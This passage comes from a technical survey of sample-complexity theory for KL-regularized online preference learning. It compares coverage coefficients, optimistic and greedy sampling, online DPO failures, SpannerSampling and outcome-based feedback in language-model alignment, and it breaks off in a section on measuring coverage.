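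No algorithm can avoid this delay in general. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which any learner needs at least on the order of

min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) · log N

samples, where log N measures the size of the class of candidate rewards. The lower bound holds for direct rewards and for comparisons. If the tolerated shortfall ε is larger than β, the smaller term is 1/ε² and the KL term does not help.

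### A second batch makes coverage additive

The inequality involves errors on responses from π_s, for an unknown s, but fitting controls errors only on the data. A density ratio can relate the two. Zhao and colleagues show that if π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most C for every policy π in a KL ball around π_ref, then about C·log N/(βε) samples are enough, a bound still proportional to the coverage constant C.

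They obtain a better result with a worst-case form of the coefficient D² from the offline analysis. Here D² is the smallest number such that, for every prompt x, every response y and every pair of candidate rewards R and R',

[R'(x,y) − R(x,y)]² ≤ D² · E_ref[(R' − R)²],

where the average is over prompts and responses from π_ref. The version for comparisons again ignores shifts common to all responses to a prompt.

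This coefficient depends on how the rewards of different responses are related and, unlike a density ratio, does not involve a target policy. In the earlier example with 10,000 features spaced evenly around a circle, if π_ref gives each response equally often, D² is 2, while a policy that always gives one response has a density ratio of 10,000. If the candidates are instead the 10,000 reward functions that each single out one good response, any two of them disagree on only two responses, and D² is 5,000. For linear rewards with d features, some reference policy always achieves a D² of order d, but D² for the learner's π_ref may be much larger.

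The algorithm needs only two batches of data:

1. Collect m samples from π_ref, fit a reward r̂₁ and compute its optimal policy π̂₁.
2. Collect n samples from π̂₁.
3. Fit a reward to both batches together and return its optimal policy.

The first batch must be large enough to bring the reward error below β on every response. By the definition of D², this requires a mean squared error of at most β²/D² on the data, and hence m of order D²·log N/β². The final fit includes the first batch, so its error is below β everywhere too. The reward behind any π_s then differs from r̂₁ by at most 2β. This changes the exponential factor in the policy by at most e² and the normalizing sum by at most e², so

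π_s(y|x)/π̂₁(y|x) ≤ e⁴ ≈ 55.

The second batch therefore covers every policy that matters, at a cost that depends on neither D² nor β. For comparisons the total is, up to constants,

exp(R_max) · log N · [D²/β² + 1/(βε)].

Coverage now adds only a fixed number of samples to what an online learner needs. An offline learner cannot achieve this in general, because all its samples come from π_ref. In the worst case, coverage multiplies the 1/(βε) term in its sample complexity.

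The one-off coverage term can still make up most of the bound. With 10,000 candidates, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 500,000 + 1,000, and the first term stays larger until ε falls below β/D² = 0.00002. The guarantee based on density ratios is worse. It replaces the bracket with 10 million, because at this β the KL ball includes policies that always give the same response. In the circle example, the bracket is only 200 + 1,000. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether coverage can also be additive when the only assumption is a bounded density ratio in the KL ball.

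### Optimism in place of coverage

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed the assumption about π_ref. In each round, their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits a reward r̂_t, adds a bonus b_t(x,y) that is larger for less explored responses, and plays the policy that is optimal for r̂_t + b_t. With high probability, r̂_t + b_t is at least the true reward for every response, which is why the algorithm is named after upper confidence bounds.

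This settles which π_s matters. Let Δ now be r̂_t + b_t − r, which is never negative. As s increases, π_s shifts probability towards responses with a large Δ, so the average of Δ² under π_s increases as well. It is largest at s = 1, where π_s is the policy π_t that the learner plays. Since Δ is at most 2b_t,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π_t) ≤ (1/β) · E_{π_t}[Δ²] ≤ (4/β) · E_{π_t}[b_t²].

With pessimism, the average is largest at π* instead, so an offline learner needs data that cover π*. An optimistic learner needs data that cover π_t, which it collects in the same round.

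Squaring the bonus changes how fast regret grows. If b_t shrinks like √(d/t), the bonuses sum to about 2√(dT) over T rounds, but their squares sum to about d·log T.

The eluder dimension d makes this precise. For a sequence of prompts and responses, define the uncertainty of the pair in round t by

U_t² = sup_{R,R'} [R(x_t,y_t) − R'(x_t,y_t)]² / (λ + Σ_{i<t} [R(x_i,y_i) − R'(x_i,y_i)]²),

where λ > 0 is a constant. It is large if two candidate rewards that nearly agree on all earlier data disagree on the new response. Then d is the largest possible value of Σ_t min(1, U_t²) over all sequences of length T. Zhao and colleagues prove that

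Reg(T) ≤ c · (d/β) · log(N·T/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a constant. Online-to-batch conversion turns this into about d·log N/(βε) samples.

For linear rewards, d is of the order of the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. For the 10,000 candidates that each favour one response, it is at least of order 10,000, because the responses already tried may not predict the reward of an untried one. The bound no longer depends on how well π_ref covers the responses, but it still grows with the number of responses to search when the learner doesn't know which are good.

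The eluder dimension takes a supremum over all sequences of responses, including those that no sensible policy would produce, so it does not shrink when strong regularization keeps every candidate policy close to π_ref. Coverability and the SEC can shrink because they average over the responses of actual policies. At β = 0.2, the coverability of the 10,000 candidate policies is only 146, while the eluder dimension of their rewards is the same as at any other β.

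For K responses with unrelated rewards and no prompt, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows when logarithmic growth begins. If T is at least K/β², any algorithm has regret of at least order

(K/β) · log(β²T/K)

on some problem. If T is smaller, the lower bound is √(KT), up to a logarithm of K, just as without a KL term. A version of KL-UCB attains both bounds up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 responses and β = 0.1, the fast regime starts after about a million rounds. Before that, the worst-case average regret per round is more than about β.

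Zhao and colleagues analyse rewards that the learner observes directly, citing training for reasoning, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. They say only in a remark that the method extends to comparisons. Wang and colleagues later gave optimistic algorithms for comparisons, whose bounds also depend on an eluder dimension. Computing the bonus remains difficult for a large neural network because it requires searching over pairs of reward functions that fit the data.

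### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues dispense with the bonus. In each round their learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood, samples one response from the policy that is optimal for it and the other from π_ref, and adds the comparison to its data. Without optimism, the relevant π_s could lie anywhere between π* and π_t. They deal with this by using the bound on density ratios from the KL term. With rewards between 0 and 1, replacing π_s with π_t in the inequality costs a factor of at most exp(2/β), and the rest of the proof resembles the one for KL-UCB. The result is

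Reg(T) ≤ (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(N·T/δ).

Wang and colleagues noticed that the same ratio bound makes the eluder dimension unnecessary. With direct rewards, the fit in round t limits the total squared error over the earlier policies:

Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[(r̂_t − r)²] ≤ c · log(N·T/δ).

Every one of these policies gives each response at least exp(−2/β) times as often as π_s does. Each of the t − 1 terms is therefore at least exp(−2/β)·E_{π_s}[(r̂_t − r)²], and rearranging gives

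E_{π_s}[(r̂_t − r)²] ≤ c · exp(2/β) · log(N·T/δ)/(t − 1).

Summing 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives about log T, so regret is of order (1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T·log(N·T/δ). The KL term keeps past policies from giving any response zero probability, so every old sample remains useful. The result also extends to comparisons, both with a Bradley–Terry reward and with general win probabilities.

The bound for greedy sampling thus has a factor of exp(2/β) in place of the eluder dimension. If d is 10,000, the two are equal at β ≈ 0.22. The greedy bound is better when regularization is stronger than this, but the optimistic bound quickly becomes far better as regularization weakens. The table lists the factor multiplying log(N·T/δ) in each bound, ignoring the unspecified constants for KL-UCB and for the bound of Wang and colleagues.

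| Guarantee | Feedback | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB, Zhao and colleagues | Rewards | d | 10·d |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | Rewards | 7.4·log T | 5 × 10⁹·log T |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Bradley–Terry comparisons | 80·d | 5 × 10¹⁰·d |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | General comparisons | 130,000·d | 2 × 10⁴³·d |

A learner that stays at π_ref forever loses at most 1 per round, so a regret bound is uninformative until it falls below T. With β = 0.1, two candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the Bradley–Terry bound for greedy sampling becomes informative only after about 1.7 trillion rounds, even if d = 1, and the bound without d after about 5 trillion. The bound for KL-UCB needs about 80 rounds if its hidden constant is 1. XPO's guarantee has the slower √T rate but no exponential in 1/β. For two policies with a coverability of 2, and again with a hidden constant of 1, it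 becomes informative after about 1.6 million comparisons. At this β, a logarithmic rate in T therefore matters much less than a moderate constant.

Wu and colleagues' experiments use much stronger regularization. They simulate six responses with five-dimensional features. At β = 1, greedy sampling and two levels of optimism give similar regret curves, with greedy sampling slightly worse as the rounds accumulate. Further runs use β = 1/2 and 1/3, where exp(2/β) is 55 and 403. Kang repeated the Bradley–Terry experiment at the same three values, drawing both responses from the current policy, and measured only the reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks first. This loss stopped accumulating after roughly 100 rounds. The learner can identify the best response long before its policy matches all the probabilities in π*, and low regularized regret requires that match.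 Neither experiment tests small β, where the greedy bounds become weak.

The exponential matters even more when the goal is reward alone. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts the greedy guarantee of Wu and colleagues into a bound without the KL term, assuming that every policy in the class has a bounded KL divergence from π_ref. The conversion again adds a term of up to β times that divergence. Keeping exp(2/β) below T requires β to be at least 2/log T, so the added term is at least 2/log T times the divergence, or 0.36 for a divergence of 5 and 10¹² rounds. A bound of order d/β allows a much smaller β, and the best choice gives the familiar 1/√T. Both bounds lose the fast rate, but the greedy one becomes much weaker.

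### Greedy sampling and the failure of online DPO

Greedy sampling is provably efficient, yet online DPO, which is also greedy, can fail for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. The two theorems are compatible because the bound for greedy sampling is also exponential in 1/β.

At β = 0.1, the failure result of Xie and colleagues does not conflict with the bound of Wu and colleagues, because the failure result applies only to smaller β, and its formula would give fewer than two wasted rounds. At β = 0.01, the total regret of online DPO in the example of Xie and colleagues can reach about 50,000, but the multiplier in the bound of Wu and colleagues is about 8 × 10⁸⁹.

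Their greedy algorithm can fail in the same example, even though it takes its second response from π_ref. As long as it plays π_ref, both responses come from π_ref, so it gets the same uninformative comparisons as online DPO. If the two candidate rewards are the true one and a constant one, for which π_ref is optimal, the algorithm can break the tie in favour of the constant reward. Its regret can then reach the order of exp(1/(8β)).

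Wu and colleagues left open whether the exponential factor in their bound is necessary. The example shows that some factor exponential in 1/β is necessary, because with two candidates the eluder dimension and the logarithms in their bound are only polynomial in 1/β after that many rounds. The exponent could still be much smaller than 2/β. At β = 0.1, a lower bound of exp(1/(8β)) is only about 3.5, while the factor exp(2/β) in the upper bound is about 485 million, so the actual size of the factor for greedy sampling at such values of β remains unclear.

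### Coverage that improves between batches

The factor exp(2/β) reflects the assumption that all the policies a learner plays are equally bad sources of data. If the learner is making progress, its later policies resemble π* and should cover it much better than π_ref does. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) track this change from batch to batch for online DPO without an exploration bonus. Each iteration of the algorithm draws n pairs of responses from the current policy and minimizes the DPO loss on the new batch alone.

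Their policies have the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩), where φ(x,y) is a known d-dimensional feature vector with norm at most 1 and θ has norm at most B. The optimal policy has weights θ*, so the reward is β·⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If rewards have a range of about 1, B is about 1/β.

Coverage here compares features instead of probabilities. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of response features under π, averaged over prompts. A policy π covers π* with coefficient C if, in every direction, the variance given by V(π*) is at most C times that given by V(π). The smallest such C never exceeds the largest density ratio of π* to π and can be far smaller. Let C(r) be the largest value of this coefficient among policies whose weights lie within distance r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^{2r}.

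If the current weights are within r_k of θ*, then after the next batch they are, with high probability, within r_{k+1}, where

r_{k+1}² = A · C(r_k)/n.

The factor A includes the dimension, the flatness of the Bradley–Terry curve and logarithms. Each improvement in the policy reduces C(r_k), which makes the next batch more informative.

Suppose B = 5, C(r) = e^{2r}, and the batch is just large enough to halve the initial distance. The recursion then gives:

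| Policy that supplies the batch | Distance from θ* before the batch | Coverage coefficient | Distance after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 5 | 22,026 | 2.5 |
| After one update | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| After two updates | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| After three updates | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

The distance then stays at about 0.017, the limit set by the noise in n comparisons. A learner that kept sampling from π_ref would need about 21,000 batches of the same size to get an equally good bound. With batches five times smaller, the first bound would be 5.6, which is larger than the initial distance, so the argument would fail at the first step.

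To guarantee that the distance shrinks by a factor κ < 1 in each of K iterations, down to the noise limit, Kim and colleagues require a batch size of at least order

n ≥ C(B) · d · exp(4βB) · log(βBKn/δ)/(λκ²),

where λ is the smallest variance of the features under π* in any direction. They also assume that C(r) grows regularly with r. With βB of order 1, and ignoring d, λ and logarithms, reaching a distance ε takes a total of about

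max(B²/ε², C(B) · log(B/ε))

comparisons. They prove that an offline learner with data from π_ref needs at least on the order of C(B)/ε² in the worst case. In their terms, the overhead on top of coverage falls exponentially, from 1/ε² to log(1/ε). The total still contains B²/ε², however, so it is not logarithmic in 1/ε.

This agrees with the two-batch result of 2024. The KL divergence between two of these policies is at most the squared distance between their weights, so the regularized shortfall after the last batch is of order β·B²/n, or 1/(βn) when B = 1/β. The amount of data the learner needs before the fast rate begins again depends on coverage, and it can again be exponential in B. When B = 10 (β = 0.1), the general bound e^{2B} is about 485 million. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which C(B) is about e^{1.41B}/d, which is 1.4 million divided by d for the same B.

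Because of the factor 1/λ, the result also requires the optimal policy's responses to vary in every direction of the features, which they do not if the policy almost always gives the same response. In the example where online DPO fails, λ is about exp(−3/(8β)). The required batch is therefore larger than the number of rounds for which online DPO can remain stuck, so the two results do not conflict.

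All of this assumes that the DPO loss keeps π_ref as its reference. Some iterative methods instead penalize distance from the previous policy. Kim and colleagues point out that each exact update then multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after K updates the policy is the optimal one for β/K. As K grows, the policy collapses onto the highest-reward response and does not converge to π*, regardless of coverage.

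If C(r) grows faster than r², a developer dividing a fixed labelling budget between batches can shrink them geometrically after the first one, because coverage improves faster than the required accuracy increases. About log B iterations and one large final batch then achieve the same error, with a total of order C(B) + B²/ε² labels. This puts most of the labelling at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

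Kim and colleagues also remove both C(B) and λ by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. They compute this distribution in advance to make the features vary as much as possible in every direction. Two batches of about d·B²/ε² comparisons are then enough, with the error measured along the directions in which responses from π* vary. The fixed distribution resembles the ideal data distribution in the definition of coverability, but the learner can compute it because it knows the features. This requires a separate optimization for every prompt, and someone has to supply the chosen responses even if π_ref would almost never write them. If the rewards of 10,000 responses are unrelated, d is itself about 10,000, and the fixed distribution has to include them all.

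## Why collecting one's own data does not remove the cost

An online learner can ask raters about responses that π_ref would almost never give, so it does not depend on an existing dataset containing a good response. It still has to find one. If nothing predicts which response is good, the learner must try a large share of the candidates, and coverability reflects how long that search takes. If other responses give clues about which one is good, the search can be much shorter than coverability suggests. Even then, producing the right responses can take far more effort than labelling them.

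### A lower bound for search

Suppose one of M responses has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. When two responses with reward 0 are compared, each wins with probability 1/2, regardless of which other response is good. Repeating the comparison can rule out both responses, but it provides no evidence about which of the others is good.

To turn this into a bound, replace the rater with a fair coin. The learner makes T comparisons, which involve at most 2T different responses, and then returns a policy. The coin tosses don't depend on which response is good, so the good one is among those compared with probability at most 2T/M. If it is not among them, a real rater's labels would have had the same distribution as the coin tosses, and the learner would have behaved in the same way. The policy it returns then gives the good response with probability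 1/M on average. Altogether,

expected reward ≤ (2T + 1)/M.

An expected reward of 1/2 therefore requires T ≥ M/4 − 1/2, or 2,500 comparisons for 10,000 responses, however cleverly the learner chooses them.

This bound assumes that every comparison with the good response is conclusive. Real labels are noisy, and if the good response is better by only ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to detect the difference and M/ε² to complete the search. As in Chen and Jiang's tree, the number of hypotheses does not explain why so many comparisons are needed. Foster and Rakhlin use almost the same example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* to show that no regret bound of the form √(T·log|F|) can hold for every class F of reward functions.

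The freedom to choose data is still valuable. If π_ref gives the good response once in a billion samples, a dataset of pairs from π_ref needs about 500 million pairs to include it once on average. A learner that has a list of 10,000 candidates and can show any of them to raters needs only some multiple of 10,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons it needs depends on the number of candidates instead of the coverage of π_ref. Without regularization, the number of candidates equals the coverability of their optimal policies. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in this problem.

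### Responses that reveal the answer

The lower bound assumes that no response gives a clue about any other. Suppose instead that there are M = 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), numbered from 0, and 20 additional responses called probes. Each probe corresponds to one binary digit of the good candidate's number, and its reward is 1/2 if that digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. With eight candidates and three probes, for example, rewards of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 give the binary number 101, so candidate 5 is the good one.

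The learner can compare each probe with an arbitrary candidate, which almost certainly has reward 0. The probe wins 62% of the time if its digit is 1 and 50% of the time if the digit is 0. About 600 comparisons per probe, or 12,000 in total, are enough to read all 20 digits with less than a 3% chance of error. Without the probes, the lower bound is about 262,000 comparisons. In general, the number of comparisons with probes is of order log M times a much smaller factor for the repetitions.

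Without regularization, the coverability of the class is M with or without the probes, because each of the M candidate policies always gives its own response and never a probe. The eluder dimension also stays of order M, since a learner could still go through the candidates one by one. Low coverability is therefore sufficient for efficient learning, but not always necessary.

Optimistic learners do no better than one would expect from the coefficient. A probe's reward is at most 1/2 under every hypothesis, while any candidate the learner has not ruled out might have reward 1. An optimistic learner therefore always prefers such a candidate and never plays a probe. Foster and Rakhlin point out that posterior sampling, which draws a plausible hypothesis at random and plays its best response, never plays a probe for the same reason.

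The idea goes back to a 2011 paper by Amin, Kearns and Syed. In *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, Jun and Zhang (2020) study a version in which the candidates have nearly equal rewards. One of K₀ candidates has reward 1 and the others have reward 1 − ε, but under the competing hypotheses one of the others has reward 1 + ε instead. With K responses in total and probe rewards of 0 or Λ, optimistic algorithms have regret of order (K/ε)·log T, while using the probes reduces this to order (log K/Λ²)·log T. The ratio of the first bound to the second grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

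Jun and Zhang's algorithm selects the hypothesis with the lowest maximum reward among those not yet ruled out, then plays the responses that would be most informative if that hypothesis were true. But seeking information is not always better than optimism. They also find that an oracle given the true rewards, exploring in the proportions optimal for very long runs, can do worse than an optimistic algorithm in shorter runs.

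A measure that accounts for probes has to consider responses that no optimal policy gives. Foster and Rakhlin present one, the decision-estimation coefficient. Given an estimated reward function f̂, it is

min_p max_f E_{y∼p}[max_{y'} f(y') − f(y) − γ·(f(y) − f̂(y))²].

The learner chooses a distribution p over responses, and the maximum is then taken over candidate reward functions f, which gives the worst case for that p. The first two terms are the regret if f is true. The last term measures how strongly the data would contradict f̂ in that case, and γ > 0 sets how much regret the learner accepts in return for this information.

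When f̂ is one of the candidate reward functions, the learner can use the probes to keep the coefficient small by playing the best response under f̂ with probability 1 − q and a random probe with probability q. If that response is also best under the true reward function, the expected regret is at most q. If it is not, at least one probe's reward differs from its estimate by 1/2, so the average squared error is at least q/(4·log₂M). Choosing q = 4·log₂M/γ makes the last term cancel all the regret in this second case, so the coefficient is at most 4·log₂M/γ. For M responses with unrelated rewards, the coefficient is (M − 1)/(4γ).

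An algorithm that chooses p in this way has regret of at most T times the coefficient, plus γ times the total squared estimation error. For a finite class F and the best γ, its regret is of order √(M·T·log|F|) when the rewards are unrelated and √(log(M)·T·log|F|) with the probes.

These results assume that the learner observes rewards directly. In preference learning, the learner could use probes as the second response in each pair, since that response often does not count towards regret. An algorithm that always draws the second response from π_ref might even learn from probes without being designed to, if π_ref generates them often enough.

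### Linear rewards

If the reward ⟨φ(y), θ*⟩ is linear in d known features, a comparison between two poor responses can help identify a good response that no rater has seen. For a language model, this is a more natural source of information than responses that spell out the best answer in binary.

How many responses does the learner have to try? Let p be a distribution over responses and Σ = E_p[φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ]. If the learner's estimate of the weights is θ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its squared error on any response y:

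⟨φ(y), θ − θ*⟩² ≤ φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) · E_p[⟨φ, θ − θ*⟩²].

The largest value of the first factor corresponds to the coefficient D² in the two-batch method. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem guarantees that some distribution p, called a G-optimal design, keeps this value at or below d. With n labels from this distribution, the mean squared error on the data is of order d/n, so the error on any response is of order d/√n. Keeping the error within ε on every response therefore takes about d²/ε² labels, even with millions of responses.

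The benefit depends on the exact form of the reward function. Foster and Rakhlin note that replacing ⟨φ(y), θ*⟩ with max(0, ⟨φ(y), θ*⟩), the output of a single artificial neuron, can make the eluder dimension exponential in d. Such a reward can be zero for most responses, where it has no slope to guide the learner.

### Labels and sampled responses

The bounds so far count only labels. A learner must know the features of every response to compute a G-optimal design, but a language model has no list of its possible responses. In practice, the learner discovers responses by sampling from the model. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count these samples separately from the labels.

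The setting is the linear softmax model, π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β), in which the optimal policy is π_θ*. The learner can sample a response from π_θ for any weights θ, and it sees a response's features only after sampling it. In a weaker form of access, it can sample only from π_ref. Sampling a response uses no labels unless the learner asks for its reward. Let C be the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and π_ref.

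Their lower bound, which came up earlier in connection with GOLF's computing time, uses one prompt and one hidden good response y*. The reference policy gives y* with a small probability p₀ and otherwise gives a useless null response. The feature vector of y* is the hidden unit vector θ*, and every other response has a feature vector of zero. The policy π_θ therefore gives y* with probability

p₀·e^{⟨θ,θ*⟩/β} / (1 − p₀ + p₀·e^{⟨θ,θ*⟩/β}).

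Choosing a different θ helps only if it points towards θ*, and until y* appears the learner has no idea which direction that is. For a random direction in d dimensions, the chance that ⟨θ, θ*⟩ exceeds β is at most e^{−β²d/2}. Otherwise the exponential is at most e, and y* is still about as rare as under π_ref. The rest of the proof resembles the coin argument. Foster and colleagues compare the real run with one in which every sample is the null response and every reward is zero, and show that the two rarely differ before the learner has paid for the search. A learner that does not ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses must draw on the order of

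min(e^{β²d/2}, e^{1/(2β)}, C)

samples, where C stands for the upper limit on coverage in the problem. At β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, each of the two exponentials is about 22,000.

In this problem, a learner can keep sampling from π_ref without labelling anything until it draws a non-null response, and then ask for a few labels. Active exploration can therefore remove the dependence on C from the number of labels, but not from the number of samples.

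### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of samples polynomial in C. It uses only samples from π_ref and works in two phases.

In the first phase, the learner draws many pairs of responses to each prompt. It requests labels for a pair only if the difference v between the two feature vectors points in a direction that earlier labelled pairs have not covered well, that is, if

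vᵀΣ⁻¹v > ν², where Σ = λI + the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs already labelled.

Here λ is a small positive constant and ν is a threshold. Each labelled pair enlarges Σ in its own direction, so only about d/ν² pairs can pass this test, ignoring logarithmic factors, no matter how many the learner draws. The learner needs many draws to find the directions that matter for the optimal policy. If 10% of the optimal policy's responses are of some kind, π_ref produces that kind at least 0.1/C of the time, so the learner needs at most about 10·C draws to find one.

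In the second phase, the learner fits the weights to all the labelled data, samples from a policy based on them, and requests more labels. The policy uses the learned reward only where the first phase provides support. For a response ỹ from π_ref, it gives

π̄(y|x,ỹ) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, v⟩/β) if vᵀΣ⁻¹v ≤ ν², and ∝ π_ref(y|x) otherwise,

where v = φ(x,y) − φ(x,ỹ). To sample from this policy, the learner draws responses from π_ref and accepts each with a probability proportional to the additional factor.

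This truncation limits the number of draws that sampling requires. Let s be the error of the fitted weights, measured by √((θ−θ*)ᵀΣ(θ−θ*)), which is of order R_max·√d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in any reward difference that the policy uses is at most s·ν. Setting ν = β/s makes this bound β, so the exponential factor is wrong by at most a factor of e. For most prompts, the density ratio to π_ref is then of the same order as C, and about C draws produce one accepted response. Without the truncation, a wrong estimate could favour responses that are far rarer under π_ref.

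Zhao and colleagues also relied on reward errors below β in their two-batch method, where coverage added a fixed number of labels. In SpannerSampling, coverage by π_ref affects only the number of samples. The table gives the requirements in the linear softmax model with direct rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Labels | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can grow with C | One per label |
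| XPO | d²/ε² | One per label, plus whatever its optimization requires |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(β·min(ε, β)) | C·(labels)²/β² |

With d = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bounds for SpannerSampling are 100,000 labels and 10¹² times C samples. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors in the sample bound can be smaller. If the labels are comparisons instead of direct rewards, the number of labels grows by a factor of order exp(R_max). Even after training, each response from the final policy takes about C draws from π_ref.

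XPO's small number of labels is consistent with the lower bound on samples. XPO's exploration bonus contains log π(ỹ|x), and the sum that normalizes this probability includes responses the learner has not yet seen. Minimizing the bonus can therefore require many more samples or a long computation.

Foster and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every method that requests labels only for responses from policies of the form π_θ, such as online DPO and XPO. No such method can use only polynomially many labels and also run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ. The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for certain logic problems. In the proof, the features encode a logical formula, and π_θ almost always gives an uninformative response unless θ encodes an assignment that satisfies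 a large fraction of the formula's clauses. Finding a policy that produces informative responses is therefore as hard as finding such an assignment. SpannerSampling avoids the problem because its truncated policies are not of the form π_θ.

For long texts, C can be very large because density ratios multiply across tokens. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of each of 30 tokens, the ratio for the whole text is 2³⁰, or about a billion. A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues learns token by token and replaces C with the largest ratio for a single token, which is 2 here. It requires the optimal policy to have the linear softmax form at every token, which is not guaranteed by a reward that is linear in the features of the text.

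### Feedback on whole outcomes

A rater who compares two finished answers also does not say which sentence made one better, which matters when a model learns step by step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies an agent that takes H steps and learns only the total reward at the end. Each episode produces one sampled sequence of steps and one label, so the paper's bounds limit the number of sequences and labels, but not computing time.

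Their coefficient is the coverability of individual steps, as in GOLF's guarantee, whereas XPO's is the coverability of whole responses. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each of 30 steps, and the reward of each action does not depend on the earlier ones. There are 2³⁰ sequences, and the coverability of the policies that each follow one of them is also 2³⁰. The coverability of each step is only 2. The earlier bound on the average shortfall in this setting corresponds to a number of episodes of order

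C_cov · H³ · log N/ε²,

where N measures the size of the function classes and the bound omits logarithms of the number of episodes. With C_cov = 2, H = 30 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 million times log N. With whole-sequence coverability in place of per-step coverability, a bound of order C_cov·log N/ε² would be about 100 billion times log N.

Text generation benefits only if a state more compact than the entire text so far still determines the rewards and the later steps. If the state is the entire text so far, the last state and action together are the whole response, so the two kinds of coverability coincide.

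The algorithm keeps a class of value functions and a class of reward functions that assign a reward to each step. In each round it chooses one function from each class so that the pair predicts a high total reward and fits both the observed totals and the relation between the values of successive steps. It then runs H episodes, following the new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, with a different h each time. Two episodes that switch policies one step apart help isolate that step's contribution. These additional episodes make the bound larger than GOLF's by a factor of about H.

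Choosing the rewards and values together is essential. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example with two steps in which only the second choice matters:

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action a | Second step, action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent always chooses b, both functions predict a total of 0.39, so the data cannot distinguish them. A learner that fits the rewards first may settle on the false function, under which b is better. It then keeps choosing b and loses 0.01 per episode, even if it applies GOLF's optimism to the value functions after fitting the rewards. Joint optimism selects the true function because its best total is 0.40, compared with 0.39 for the false one, so the learner tries a. Online DPO can get stuck at π_ref in a similar way.

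The result extends to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The learner compares each episode with one from the reference policy. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, its objective contains the predicted advantage over that policy instead of the total reward. The bound has the same dependence on C_cov, H and ε, but its constant grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

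When each action leads to a known next state, as in text generation, a simpler version works without the completeness assumption or a separate class of reward functions. The value function then determines the reward of each step, which is the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state. The bound for this version contains H⁴ instead of H³, and its coverability coefficient is averaged over starting states.

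By these bounds, outcome feedback costs little more than step-by-step rewards when per-step coverability is low. The difference can be exponential when learning depends on the structure of the rewards instead. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove this with a problem in which the agent chooses a unit vector a from a set of N vectors in d dimensions, one of which is a hidden target v. Any two different vectors in the set have an inner product of at most 2/3. The average rewards in the two steps are

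(1/3)·[max(0, ⟨a,v⟩ − 2/3) + ⟨a,v⟩ + 1] and (1/3)·[1 − ⟨a,v⟩].

If the learner sees both rewards, the second is linear in v, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough to find the target. But in the total, the terms with ⟨a,v⟩ cancel and leave

2/3 + (1/3)·max(0, ⟨a,v⟩ − 2/3).

This is 7/9 for v and 2/3 for every other choice. A learner that sees only totals faces the search problem again and needs on the order of N episodes to come within 0.1 of the best reward. The set can contain about 1.5^{d/2} vectors. For d = 100, that is roughly 640 million, while d²/ε² is one million at ε = 0.1.

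The coverability of the candidate optimal policies is N under both kinds of feedback. This correctly indicates how hard it is to learn from totals, but greatly overstates the difficulty when the learner sees each step's reward.

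## Experiments with language models, 2024 to 2026

The experiments published with the 2024 exploration algorithms mostly compare finished models. Researchers train one model with an exploration bonus and one without, and a judge decides which gives better answers. This can show that exploration helps, but it provides little evidence on whether a particular bound is tight. To test a bound, an experimenter would have to vary the coverage coefficient, hold the rest of the problem fixed, and check whether the number of preference comparisons needed to reach a given shortfall grows as predicted. That requires a value for the coefficient, which is hard to obtain for a language model.

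### Measuring coverage in a language model

A language model assigns an exact probability to any text, so a single density ratio is easy to compute, but finding the largest ratio over all texts is much harder. Suppose π produces some response once in a million samples and π_ref produces it once in 10¹². The ratio is a million, but 10,000 samples from π miss this response 99% of the time. Sampling can therefore establish a lower bound on L-infinity concentrability but not an upper bound.

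Coverability also requires the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, and the class contains every possible setting of the weights. An experimenter can measure it only for a short list of saved models. For K models π_1, …, π_K whose average is m(y),

Σ_y max_k π_k(y) = E_{y∼m}[max_k π_k(y)/m(y)].

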